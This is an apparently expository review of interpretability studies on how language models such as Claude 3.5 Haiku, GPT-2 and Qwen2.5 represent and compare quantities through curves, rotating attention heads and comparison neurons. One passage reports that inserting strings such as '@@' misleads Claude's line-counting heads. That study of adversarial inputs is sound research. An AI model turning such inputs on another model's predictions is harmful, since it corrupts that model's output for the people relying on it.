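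Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the seven days. Activations for the early phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for the late phrases lay closer to the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation by similar amounts to clock times.

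They also changed the activation at the weekday token in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted. Moving halfway to the next day on the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction for "early" versus "late" outside the ring's plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore stores the time of day, but in a direction almost at right angles to the ring.

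The output also responded unevenly to movement along the ring. When the researchers moved the activation around the ring at constant speed at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The effect was smoother only when they changed the activation close to the output, at layer 28. The regions where the output changed little also extended outward from the ring, like seven spokes.

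In "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved 21–27% closer to the centre along one day's spoke as the odds became more even, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. This resembles Olah's idea that scaling represents intensity. In natural text, the words before a weekday mostly shifted all seven positions together. Subtracting that common shift left the activations in seven clusters.

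These results make the weekday ring look more like seven one-dimensional features arranged in a circle than one continuous feature. They also make the literal version of the mixture condition relevant again. Gupta and colleagues note that the words for weekdays explain part of the uneven response, and that a low response may not be a reliable sign of a natural state. Weekdays are also separate categories, so the result may not apply to quantities such as colour or time.

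Release dates are a better test of a continuous quantity than weekdays, because every point between two dates is also a real date. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted a curve to Llama 2-7b's activations for songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. Adding the curve's vector for a chosen year made the model more likely to give a release date near that year. The effect was strongest around layers 8 to 14 and vanished by layer 20.

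### Why the curves bend

If a model stored years along a straight line, the dot product with any direction would rise or fall steadily with the year. That would be enough to tell which of two years is greater, but no dot product could be highest for a middle decade such as the 1950s. Modell and colleagues argue that models bend such features into extra dimensions for this reason. For example, if 1900, 1950 and 2000 sit at 180°, 90° and 0° on a semicircle, their vertical coordinates are 0, 1 and 0, so a single direction can pick out 1950. In Modell's later work on release dates, single directions could roughly pick out each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Anthropic researchers have also found a bending curve for the number of characters in a line of text.

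Modell and colleagues also prove that if the cosine similarity of nearby points on such a curve depends only on how far apart their values are, then length along the curve is proportional to distance between the values. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay in almost perfect order on their curve, but recent years were further apart. Measuring each year by the logarithm of how long it fell before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, gave a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve. The researchers chose that scale after even spacing had failed, so it needs testing on other models.

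The statistics of text can also produce rings. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. Each row in a table of these frequencies is therefore the previous row shifted by one month. The main patterns in such a table are sine and cosine waves, and using a matching sine and cosine as coordinates places the months on a circle. They prove this for word embeddings, the vectors that simple models assign to words, and find that larger models match the predictions. The geometry persists even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months together.

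*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including the symmetry between musical chords that produces the circle of fifths. These results help explain how GPT-2 could have a weekday ring without being able to do weekday arithmetic.

### Comparing candidate shapes

A ring in a plot may be only one of several shapes that would fit. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a way to compare them. The researcher first specifies how far apart any two values should be under each candidate shape. For dates numbered from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), a line puts the two ends a distance of 1 apart, while a circle puts them at the same point. For each shape, the method finds the linear projection of the activations whose distances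 best match the specified ones. It then measures the remaining mismatch, called stress, on new data and selects the shape with the lowest stress.

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes on questions about time, mainly in three models with two to three billion parameters. Dates fitted a circle best, but when the question asked who was born in spring, the same dates formed separate clusters by the last token. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, but this may be because the researchers spaced the test durations logarithmically. The shapes' scores were often close, and the method can only rank the shapes the researchers include.

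They also tested whether the models use these subspaces. Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions the method found lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of under 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the subspace carries information the model needs, but not how the dates are arranged in it, because noise would do the same damage if they lay on a line or in clusters.

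The dates task required a comparison. The prompt gave the dates on which three people took a bus, and the model had to say who went first. A circle still fitted best at the last token, even though it places 31 December next to 1 January, the two dates furthest apart when ordered within a year. The circle reflects the calendar, and its fit is no evidence that the model uses it to decide which date is earlier.

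## Comparing two quantities by rotating curves: line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The bus dates example doesn't show whether a model that stores quantities on a curve also uses the curve to compare them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does so when predicting line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, with a newline wherever the next word would not fit. A model continuing such text has to predict those newlines.

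The model has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the line's width to find how many characters are left. It then has to compare that number with the length of the next word. Claude receives only tokens, so it has to work out all of these quantities itself, including the width, which it infers from earlier lines.

In one of the researchers' examples, the line width is 50 characters and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so Claude predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so Claude writes it.

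The character count is an interaction feature because a word adds to it only if no newline has come after that word. This doesn't determine how Claude stores the count.

### A count on a curve

The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count (R² = 0.985).

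A curve can also produce a score that high, so the score doesn't show that the count lies along a straight line. If the counts were evenly spaced around half a circle, the horizontal coordinate would still rise steadily across them, and the best linear probe would have an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. That this is so close to Claude's score is a coincidence, since Claude's curve is not a half circle. Karkada and colleagues show more generally that a linear probe can recover a quantity by adding up waves of different frequencies along a curve, and that each higher-frequency wave makes the estimate more precise.

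To see the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form something like a helix in the first three dimensions and a curve that twists in a more complicated way in the other three. Single activations are noisier than the averages. A classifier trained to pick the exact count from the activations after layer 1 had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters.

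The researchers also studied this curve with a sparse dictionary, which is closely related to a sparse autoencoder. Ten of its features each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. For most counts, two of these features are active, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

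Several attention heads build the curve together. Each of the main heads in layer 0 writes along what looks like a straight ray, but the sum of their outputs is curved. One of these heads attends to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line and writes a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and writes a count of about 40, adjusted for whether those tokens are long or short. Other heads switch in the same way at other points in the line. The summed output of five heads in layer 0 predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

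### Why one axis would be too coarse

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single axis could not represent 150 character counts precisely enough. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to stand out from the noise, because one character can decide whether a word fits. If neighbouring counts are δ apart, the vectors for 1 and 150 differ by 149δ, so the model would need either very long vectors for high counts or a small δ.

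Normalization makes this worse because only the vector's angle matters afterward. Suppose a model stored the count n at the point (1, n/50). After rescaling, the counts 0 and 1 are 1.1° apart, but 149 and 150 are only 0.12° apart. However long the line is, all its points fit within an angle of 180°.

A curve through several dimensions can separate its points while keeping their vectors similar in length. The most precise code would make each count's vector similar to its neighbours' vectors and orthogonal to all the others, but that would take close to 150 dimensions. Fitting this code into a few dimensions produces a rippled curve. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those further apart have negative cosine similarity, and those further apart still have positive similarity again. The researchers found this pattern, which they call ringing, in Claude's vectors. They reproduced it in a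 simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its closest neighbours and repelled the rest.

This argument explains why a curve would be efficient, but it doesn't prove that the curve developed in training for that reason. Other evidence does fit the argument. The number of characters left matters only near the end of a line, so it has a smaller range than the character count, and two dimensions hold 92% of the variance in its representation. The number probes that Yuchi and colleagues trained were too imprecise to order close numbers, which is the problem the argument predicts for numbers represented along a straight line.

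### Rotating one curve onto another

An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one activation vector by a query matrix and the other by a key matrix, then taking the dot product of the results. Here the query comes from the current token, which holds the count i. The key comes from an earlier newline token, where Claude stores the width k of the line that ended there. The widths lie on a curve much like the one for counts.

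In the paper's archival version, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report that in the activations, the vector for a count is most similar to the vector for the same width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. The matrices of one attention head, which the researchers call a boundary head, raise the similarity to almost 1, and a count then best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure. The boundary head's matrices in effect rotate one curve along the other, so the head attends most strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. Because the rotation shifts every count by a similar amount, the head works at any width.

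In a simplified version with two circles, the model stores each count i as a point at 2i degrees on a slow circle and 10i degrees on a fast one, and stores each width k the same way. The query matrix turns the count forward by five characters, which is 10° on the slow circle and 50° on the fast one. If d = k − i is the number of characters left, the dot product is cos(2°·(d − 5)) on the slow circle and cos(10°·(d − 5)) on the fast one. Both depend only on d, so the same comparison works for any width.

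| Characters left | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| 23 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The slow circle alone barely distinguishes 5 characters left from 15. The fast circle separates them better, but it gives a false match at 41, after a full turn. The average of the two has one clear peak and a weaker second one from the ringing. Attention can suppress the weaker peak. If the head multiplies the average by 20 and a filler token has a fixed score of 16, the newline gets 98% of the attention at 5 characters left and 5% at 41.

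The calculation uses the identity cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y, which is closely related to the one Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect models use for addition. An attention score can compute it in one step because the score is a bilinear form.

### Could a straight code do the same?

Gurnee and colleagues give a second reason for the extra dimensions. On a single axis, a matrix can only stretch or shift a value, so the head's score would essentially be the product i × k. No threshold on that product separates counts near the end of a line from the rest. A count of 42 on a 50-character line and a count of 21 on a 100-character line both give 2,100, although the first leaves 8 characters and the second leaves 79.

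This argument applies only to codes with a single dimension. Suppose each vector also had a coordinate that is always 1. The matrices could then turn the count into (i, 1) and the width into (1, −k), and their dot product would be i − k. This rises by one with each character and reaches zero at the limit, whatever the width. A straight code with one extra constant could therefore detect the end of the line. A 2026 study of number comparison also found straight directions for the numbers. The argument from resolution is the better explanation for the curve in Claude, because one character changes i − k by only 1 on a scale that runs to 150.

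### Several heads with different offsets

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left in the line. Its output depends on how much attention it pays to the newline, which rises and then falls as the line fills, so two different distances from the end of the line can produce the same output. One of the heads, for example, gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left.

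Claude uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different rotation. One head's output changes most when there are 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters left, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, along which the different numbers of characters left are evenly spaced. Similar groups of heads appear in several layers.

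### Does the next word fit?

The second comparison needs no rotation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters left and each length of the next word, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and bend only moderately.

As in the earlier case, the two numbers lie on separate axes, so a dot product can subtract the next word's length from the characters left. The word fits if the result is zero or more. The curves aren't perfectly straight, but one flat boundary separates the pairs of averages where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, the same boundary predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether the next token should be a newline. Some of the error comes from using only three dimensions, and some from Claude predicting the next word wrongly.

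The sparse features split the task in a similar way. Features that detect the approaching limit appear about a third of the way through the model and activate whatever the next word is. Some later features activate only when the likely next word is too long to fit, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others activate when the word will just fit, and they lower that probability. In the "aluminum" example, a feature that predicts a line break had the most influence on the output. Its two main inputs were a feature for the approaching limit and a feature for saying "aluminum".

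Claude therefore handles the two comparisons differently. In the first, count and width are at different tokens, and an attention head combines them with a bilinear form. In the second, both quantities are in the same activation vector, along nearly orthogonal directions, and a dot product can give the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the flat boundary is only a partial explanation, since Claude must also handle words that span several tokens and cases where it is unsure which word comes next.

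### Changing the count and watching the output

Causal interventions support this account of how Claude represents the count. Removing the leading dimensions of the count curve at an early layer made Claude's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, and hardly changed them elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size served as the baseline.

They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. This changed whether Claude broke the line, even when they made the replacement only within the six-dimensional subspace. The same kind of replacement worked for the two-dimensional code for characters left.

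These interventions show that Claude uses the activation's position within the subspace, but every replacement was an average taken from the curve, so they don't compare moving along the curve with cutting straight across it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) makes this comparison in other tasks and finds that distances along such curves match the differences between the corresponding outputs.

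The researchers also used their account to predict a way to mislead the model. Some counting heads attend from one newline back to the previous one, but in lists of code changes they also attend to the marker "@@". Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention to the marker and disrupted the prediction of a newline. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few very disruptive ones mostly came from code. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

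### The same geometry in other models

Claude's weights are not public, so others have looked for the curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found one in most of the model families it tested. A linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2, which is also poor at line breaking. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more.

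In the open models, unlike in Claude, the probe worked best at layer 3 or later, and in the stronger models three dimensions accounted for at least 94% of the variance among the averages. Three dimensions may still be too few to describe the code. Olah warned in Anthropic's July 2024 notes that small leftover components of a curve can look like noise and yet be essential to keeping its points apart. The helix made one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines in the test, so its period may reflect the range of counts the researchers sampled.

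*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the neatness of the curve matters. Llama-3.1-8B initially missed the correct line width by 13.5 characters on average. Training it only to bring its layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks, reduced the average miss to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

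The curve is only part of what determines Llama's accuracy, although that result seems to show that a cleaner curve makes a better counter. The ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the original model's count coordinates, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after training on the helix, so the most accurate model, the one given ordinary training, had barely changed its curve. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the average miss fell just to 12.9 characters, so most of the gain came from changes outside those coordinates. Llama does need the curve, since removing it from the original model sharply increased its errors.

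Two curves also align in a task other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 responded more strongly as the end approached, each over a different stretch of the sentence. The same heads worked on prompts with several random strings of equal length. Their keys at the end of an earlier string and their queries within the current one lay on similar curves. In two of the three heads, the match was closest when the position in the current string equalled the earlier string's length.

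To test where the model stores the length, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the earlier strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. Llama then usually predicted that the new string would end at about the shorter length. They replaced whole activation vectors, so the test shows where the length is stored, but the evidence for the shape comes from cosine similarities and plots. Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, text-table cells and haiku lines.

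### Ten features or one curve

The ten sparse features and the curve describe the same activations. With features, Claude's estimate of the count is the set of active features and their strengths, and a boundary head is a long table of interactions between features. For example, "the previous line had 40–60 characters" and "the current count is 35–50" together raise the score. With the curve, the estimate is a point and the head is a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a complexity tax, but add that they would probably not have found the curve without the features. Their first attempt, which included linear regression probes for a single number, made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't store cleanly.

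Whether the count is linear depends on which of the two descriptions is used. Each of the ten features has a direction, and adding these directions, weighted by the features' strengths, gives approximately the right vector, as in the linear representation hypothesis. But a single dot product gives only a rough value for the count as a number, because the rest of the precision lies in the other dimensions. The curve is therefore a good candidate for what Engels and colleagues call an irreducible feature, though it can still be linear in Olah's sense.

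The ten features would be more than a convenient description if those ten directions had a special role in the model. Gurnee and colleagues report some evidence that they do. Dictionaries of three sizes learned features with very similar ranges, which the researchers suggest may be because the start of the line gives the features a fixed starting point. However, some features split into versions for different line widths.

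Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found less orderly features in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder and examined how each represented curves for concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. A compact set of directions could span each curve, but the autoencoders spread it over many partly redundant features. For years, some features responded to a decade and others to the last digit. The range of values a feature responded to also depended on the type of autoencoder. Agreement among autoencoders of one type is therefore weaker evidence for ten special directions than agreement between types would be. The two studies examined different models, layers and concepts, so they don't directly contradict each other.

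The continuous description has more support here than it had for weekdays, where Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters. Character counts also fall between the feature directions. Two features are active for most counts, and the averages for 150 counts lie along a curve that includes only ten feature directions.

Whether the count is linear in Olah's sense also depends on what the length of its vector represents. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length as Claude's confidence in the count, which would fit Olah's definition. Their interventions moved the vector from one count to another without varying its length separately, so they did not test this interpretation.

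## Comparing two numbers along straight directions

The earliest detailed account of a numerical comparison in a language model describes a simpler process than Claude's line breaking, in which attention heads carry a number forward and MLPs compare it. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32.

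### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

The probability GPT-2 gave each year rose sharply just above the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, probably because wars and dynasties in its training text have typical lengths. Over 10,000 sentences, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid years by 81.7 percentage points on average. Accuracy is a separate measure, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small performs the task correctly about 99% of the time.

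To find the parts responsible, Hanna and colleagues paired each sentence with a copy whose start year ended in 01. They gave one component its input from the copy while the rest of the model ran on the original. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 then does so for years above 01, so the model's score falls. This identified seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. When only these parts received the original sentence and everything else received the copy, the model scored 72.7 points. With the roles reversed, it scored −36.6.

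The heads attend from the last token to the "32" of 1732 and copy it forward. Applying the model's final matrix directly to their output gives "32" as the top token. The MLPs of layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years above the start year, and the MLP of layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years. The MLP of layer 8 affects the output mostly through the later MLPs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) retested these links and confirmed that the MLP of layer 8 is the largest single contributor to the MLP of layer 9.

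A single neuron can't do this comparison, because it writes one fixed vector and its activation only scales that vector, so it can't move the cutoff from 32 to 60. Several neurons can move the cutoff by adding their outputs. Suppose three neurons add 1 to the scores of all years above 20, 40 and 60 respectively, and each is active only if the start year is above its own threshold. For a start year of 45, the first two are active, so years up to 20 get 0, years from 21 to 40 get 1 and later years get 2. The cutoff is then at 40 instead of 45, and more neurons would bring it closer. In GPT-2's layer 10, the ten most important of 3,072 neurons added up to a rough version of "greater than", and including more neurons made it more exact.

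In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire looked for sparse features that make the same comparison, using a dictionary of 589,824 features trained to imitate GPT-2's MLPs. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", some influential features made large years more likely almost regardless of the start year. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. One made even years more likely after odd ones, which has no obvious use here. The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, but Goodfire selected all the features using this one prompt, which favours features specific to 11.

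It is unclear whether GPT-2 uses the geometry of the years. When projected onto their two axes of greatest variation, the activation vectors at the last token are arranged clockwise by start year. But removing those axes barely changed the model's performance. Erasing everything about the start year that a linear method could read from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7. The task also can't show whether "a is larger than b" has a direction, because the sentence has no second number and the model has to score every candidate at once.

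The circuit also worked for prices ("ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17"), but it is not a general mechanism for comparing numbers. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be smaller, GPT-2 used the same circuit and still predicted larger numbers. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeated 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability.

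### The same task in other models

Heads and MLPs divide the work similarly in larger models, but the heads differ. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined a larger model in which attention heads and two middle MLPs feed the MLPs of layers 17 to 23, which have the largest direct effect on the answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, each with about a billion active parameters, on 500 sentences. Unlike the other two, OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

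Xu picked the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the last token to the start year, and replaced their outputs with average values. Xu did the same to the heads that attend to the previous token. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Loss without the five start-year heads | Loss without the previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
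| Pythia 1B | 99.6% | 68.6 | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | 99.6% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 99.6% | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Replacing five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Pythia depends heavily on its start-year heads, whereas OLMo seems to have other ways of moving the start year to the last token. OLMo's heads still contribute, since replacing them cut the average gap between the scores of valid and invalid years from 5.0 to about 3.0. Accuracy did not reflect this drop because the valid years still scored higher. Xu replaced only attention heads, so the results show how the start year reaches the last token but not how the models compare it with the candidate years.

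The list of important heads depends on the method, even for GPT-2 small. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads using gradients from several paraphrases of each sentence, without the 01 copies. Two heads appeared specific to comparison, one in layer 9 that was on Hanna's list and one in layer 10 that wasn't. They raised the right answers' scores in the year and price versions of the task but in none of ten other tasks. Nine heads in the first three layers helped with all twelve tasks, and had about three times as much effect on the year task as those two. So comparison also depends on general-purpose heads that a list of comparison heads may leave out.

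### How Qwen2.5 finds the larger of two numbers

A prompt that contains both numbers is a more direct test. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 28-layer model, to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is", after one worked example. It answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

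Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so the whole number 99 is first available at its second digit. After layer 13, the activation vectors for different numbers at this position lie on a curve, but their component along one direction, u, rises steadily with the number, roughly as its logarithm. At the second digit of 61, the size of 61 is represented along another direction, v₂.

One head in layer 14 then attends from 61 back to the first number, whatever that number is, and writes its size along a new direction, v₁. The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.08. The original direction u was much closer to v₂, so copying the size along u would have mixed the two numbers, as in the earlier example where both numbers share an axis. The vector at 61 now contains

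x = f₁(99)·v₁ + f₂(61)·v₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the curves that relate each number to its coordinate. If both were exact base-2 logarithms, the coordinates would be 6.63 and 5.93. A dot product with v₁ − v₂ would then give about 0.70, and the positive sign means that the first number is larger. For 12 and 61 it would give −2.35.

A linear probe could therefore read the answer already, but the model uses two more layers of neurons. Each neuron in Qwen multiplies one linear function of the vector by another that has passed through a gate, so it responds strongly only in part of the plane of v₁ and v₂. Some neurons in layer 14 detect that the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare them within a limited range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative otherwise, as for 99 and 61. Together they write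 the answer along a single direction as one of two values.

The extra step may help the model compare close numbers. On the logarithmic scale, 99 and 98 differ by only 0.015, while 99 and 12 differ by 3.04, but a two-valued signal can be equally strong for both pairs. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, carry out much of this computation. When Hindupur and colleagues kept those twelve at their original values, changing the position in the plane affected the answer much less.

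### What the interventions changed

The researchers tested each step by copying part of an activation from one run into another. For example, they ran the model on "99 and 61", then on "12 and 61", and copied only the component along u from the first run into the second. The model answered 12 rather than 99, so the copied component had changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, not the number itself.

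The table shows how often the same thing happened in 400 test pairs. A success means the model gave the entire smaller number in the changed position.

| What the researchers copied | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Component along u, at the first number | 94% | not tested |
| Component along v₁, from the head's output | 46% | 0% |
| Component along v₂, at the second number | 0% | 78.5% |
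| Both coordinates in the plane, before the layer 14 MLP | 81% | 94% |
| Component along the answer direction, after layer 15 | 100% | 65% |

Copying the component along v₁ from the full activation vector, after the head's output had been added, worked in 71% of cases. The head is therefore not the only source of information about the first number. The researchers fitted the answer direction to cases in which the first number changed, which may be why the direction worked less well when the second number changed.

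Copying the whole vector at the second number changed the first digit of the answer as intended in 98% of cases, but gave the full number correctly in only 11.5%. For example, copying the vector for 70 in "55 and 70" into "55 and 33" made the model answer 30. The 3 comes from 33 and the 0 from 70, because the vector at the last digit holds that digit as well as the number's size. At the first number, copying the whole vector succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 94% for copying only the component along u, so other information in the vector counteracts the change along u.

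The researchers found u, v₁ and the answer direction by searching for directions that change the answer. Such a search can find a shortcut the model doesn't normally use. A second search for u reached almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99), and the head and neurons provide separate evidence. The researchers claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, so Qwen might still compare numbers correctly without them.

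The choice of pairs matters more for the question of precision. The numbers in the intervention tests had different first digits and were at least 10 apart, but 1,530 (19%) of the 8,010 pairs that Qwen answered correctly are less than 10 apart. For a pair like 61 and 62, the interventions don't show whether the model uses the same plane or compares the digits, which other models store separately.

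*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests that models may also split the size of a quantity into parts. It tested Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. The interventions that best controlled the answer changed two differences at the end of the second quantity, one between the logarithms of the numbers and one between the logarithms of the units. Interventions on the total length of each quantity worked less well. For 5 km and 700 m, the base-10 differences are −2.15 for the numbers and +3 for the units, which add up to 0.85, the logarithm of the true ratio of about 7. Adding the differences would give an exact comparison if the model weighted them equally, and an approximate one otherwise.

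### Three numbers

Finding the largest of three numbers needs neurons even where comparing two does not, at least when the numbers are encoded as logarithms. Suppose each number adds its logarithm along its own direction, and the feature is "the third number is the largest". This is false for 40, 10, 21 and for 10, 40, 21, but true for 20, 20, 21. Since log 40 + log 10 = 2 log 20, the vectors for the two false cases add up to twice the vector for the true case. By the same argument as for XOR, no single dot product and threshold can classify all three correctly.

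Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen reuses its method for comparing two numbers when it compares three. Two heads in layer 14 copy the sizes of the first two numbers to the third, so the vector there holds three sizes along three directions. Neurons again compare sizes within small regions and write to a single direction a yes-or-no answer for whether the current number is the largest so far. The model also computes this answer at the second number.

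Those answers are enough to find the maximum, which is the most recent number with a "yes", or the first number if neither the second nor the third has one. For 40, 90 and 70, the second number is the largest so far and the third is not, so the maximum is 90. At the last token, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number, and two axes of the resulting vector show that position. The researchers suspect that the model searches backwards for the most recent "yes", but they did not establish how the head works.

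The causal evidence is weaker for three numbers than for two. Changing one direction rarely changed the whole answer, so the researchers instead measured how far it shifted the candidate answers' scores. The directions for the first and third numbers had clear effects at the third number. The second number's direction had little effect there, which is consistent with the model having already compared the first two numbers at the second.

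### Straight and curved codes

The title of the study by Hindupur and colleagues is a response to that of the line-breaking study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In Claude, an attention head compares the two numbers, whereas in Qwen the head only copies the first number and MLP neurons do the comparison.

The tasks also need different results. Qwen's task is only to find which number is larger, so any code that keeps the numbers in order works, even one that squeezes large numbers together. Claude's task requires the number of characters left, which a straight logarithmic code would not give. The difference in logarithms is the same for a count of 42 on a 50-character line and a count of 84 on a 100-character line, but the first leaves 8 characters and the second leaves 16.

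The ranges are similar, at 90 two-digit numbers and 150 character counts, but the experiments tested different levels of precision. Line breaking depends on single characters, whereas Qwen's intervention tests left out close pairs. The Qwen result therefore doesn't refute the argument that a single axis is too coarse for 150 neighbouring values, or rule out the possibility that Qwen uses a different method for close numbers.

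The two findings are compatible. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered quantities and to finding the maximum, and they also found a curve in Qwen's activations. But the Qwen study undermines the inference that a model computes with a curve because its activations contain one. Copying only the component along u gives a vector with 99's u coordinate and 12's other coordinates. This vector generally lies off the curve, yet the model still treated the number as large. Similarly, Llama stores the months in a ring but does calendar arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers.

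A better test would vary the required precision within one model by repeating the Qwen interventions for pairs that differ by 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50. It would compare copying u alone with copying the few dimensions that contain the curve. If the two worked equally well at every gap, the curve would be unnecessary for this task. If u failed for close pairs while the larger subspace still worked, the model would need the extra dimensions for precision. The copies would have to leave out the individual digits, since a whole-vector copy can produce a mixture like 30.

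Another test would keep the numbers but change the question, for example by asking whether two numbers differ by less than five. This requires a distance, as line breaking does. If the same model used u for "which is larger" and several dimensions for "how close", the difference in task would explain the studies' different results better than the difference in model. Llama-3.1-8B would suit this test because it has a curve for character counts. Researchers could also run the line-breaking task on it and change the count along its single best direction.

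## Quadratic and bilinear ways to read a feature

Qwen's comparison neurons and Claude's boundary heads both combine two numbers by multiplying one reading of the activations by another. A probe that multiplies readings in the same way can detect features that no single dot product can, and it is still simple enough for a researcher to work out what it detects from its weights.

### What a quadratic form detects

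A quadratic form turns an activation vector x into one score. It multiplies the coordinates in pairs, gives each product a weight and adds up the results. With the weights in a matrix A, the score is xᵀAx. For a vector with two coordinates, this is

A₁₁x₁² + (A₁₂ + A₂₁)x₁x₂ + A₂₂x₂²

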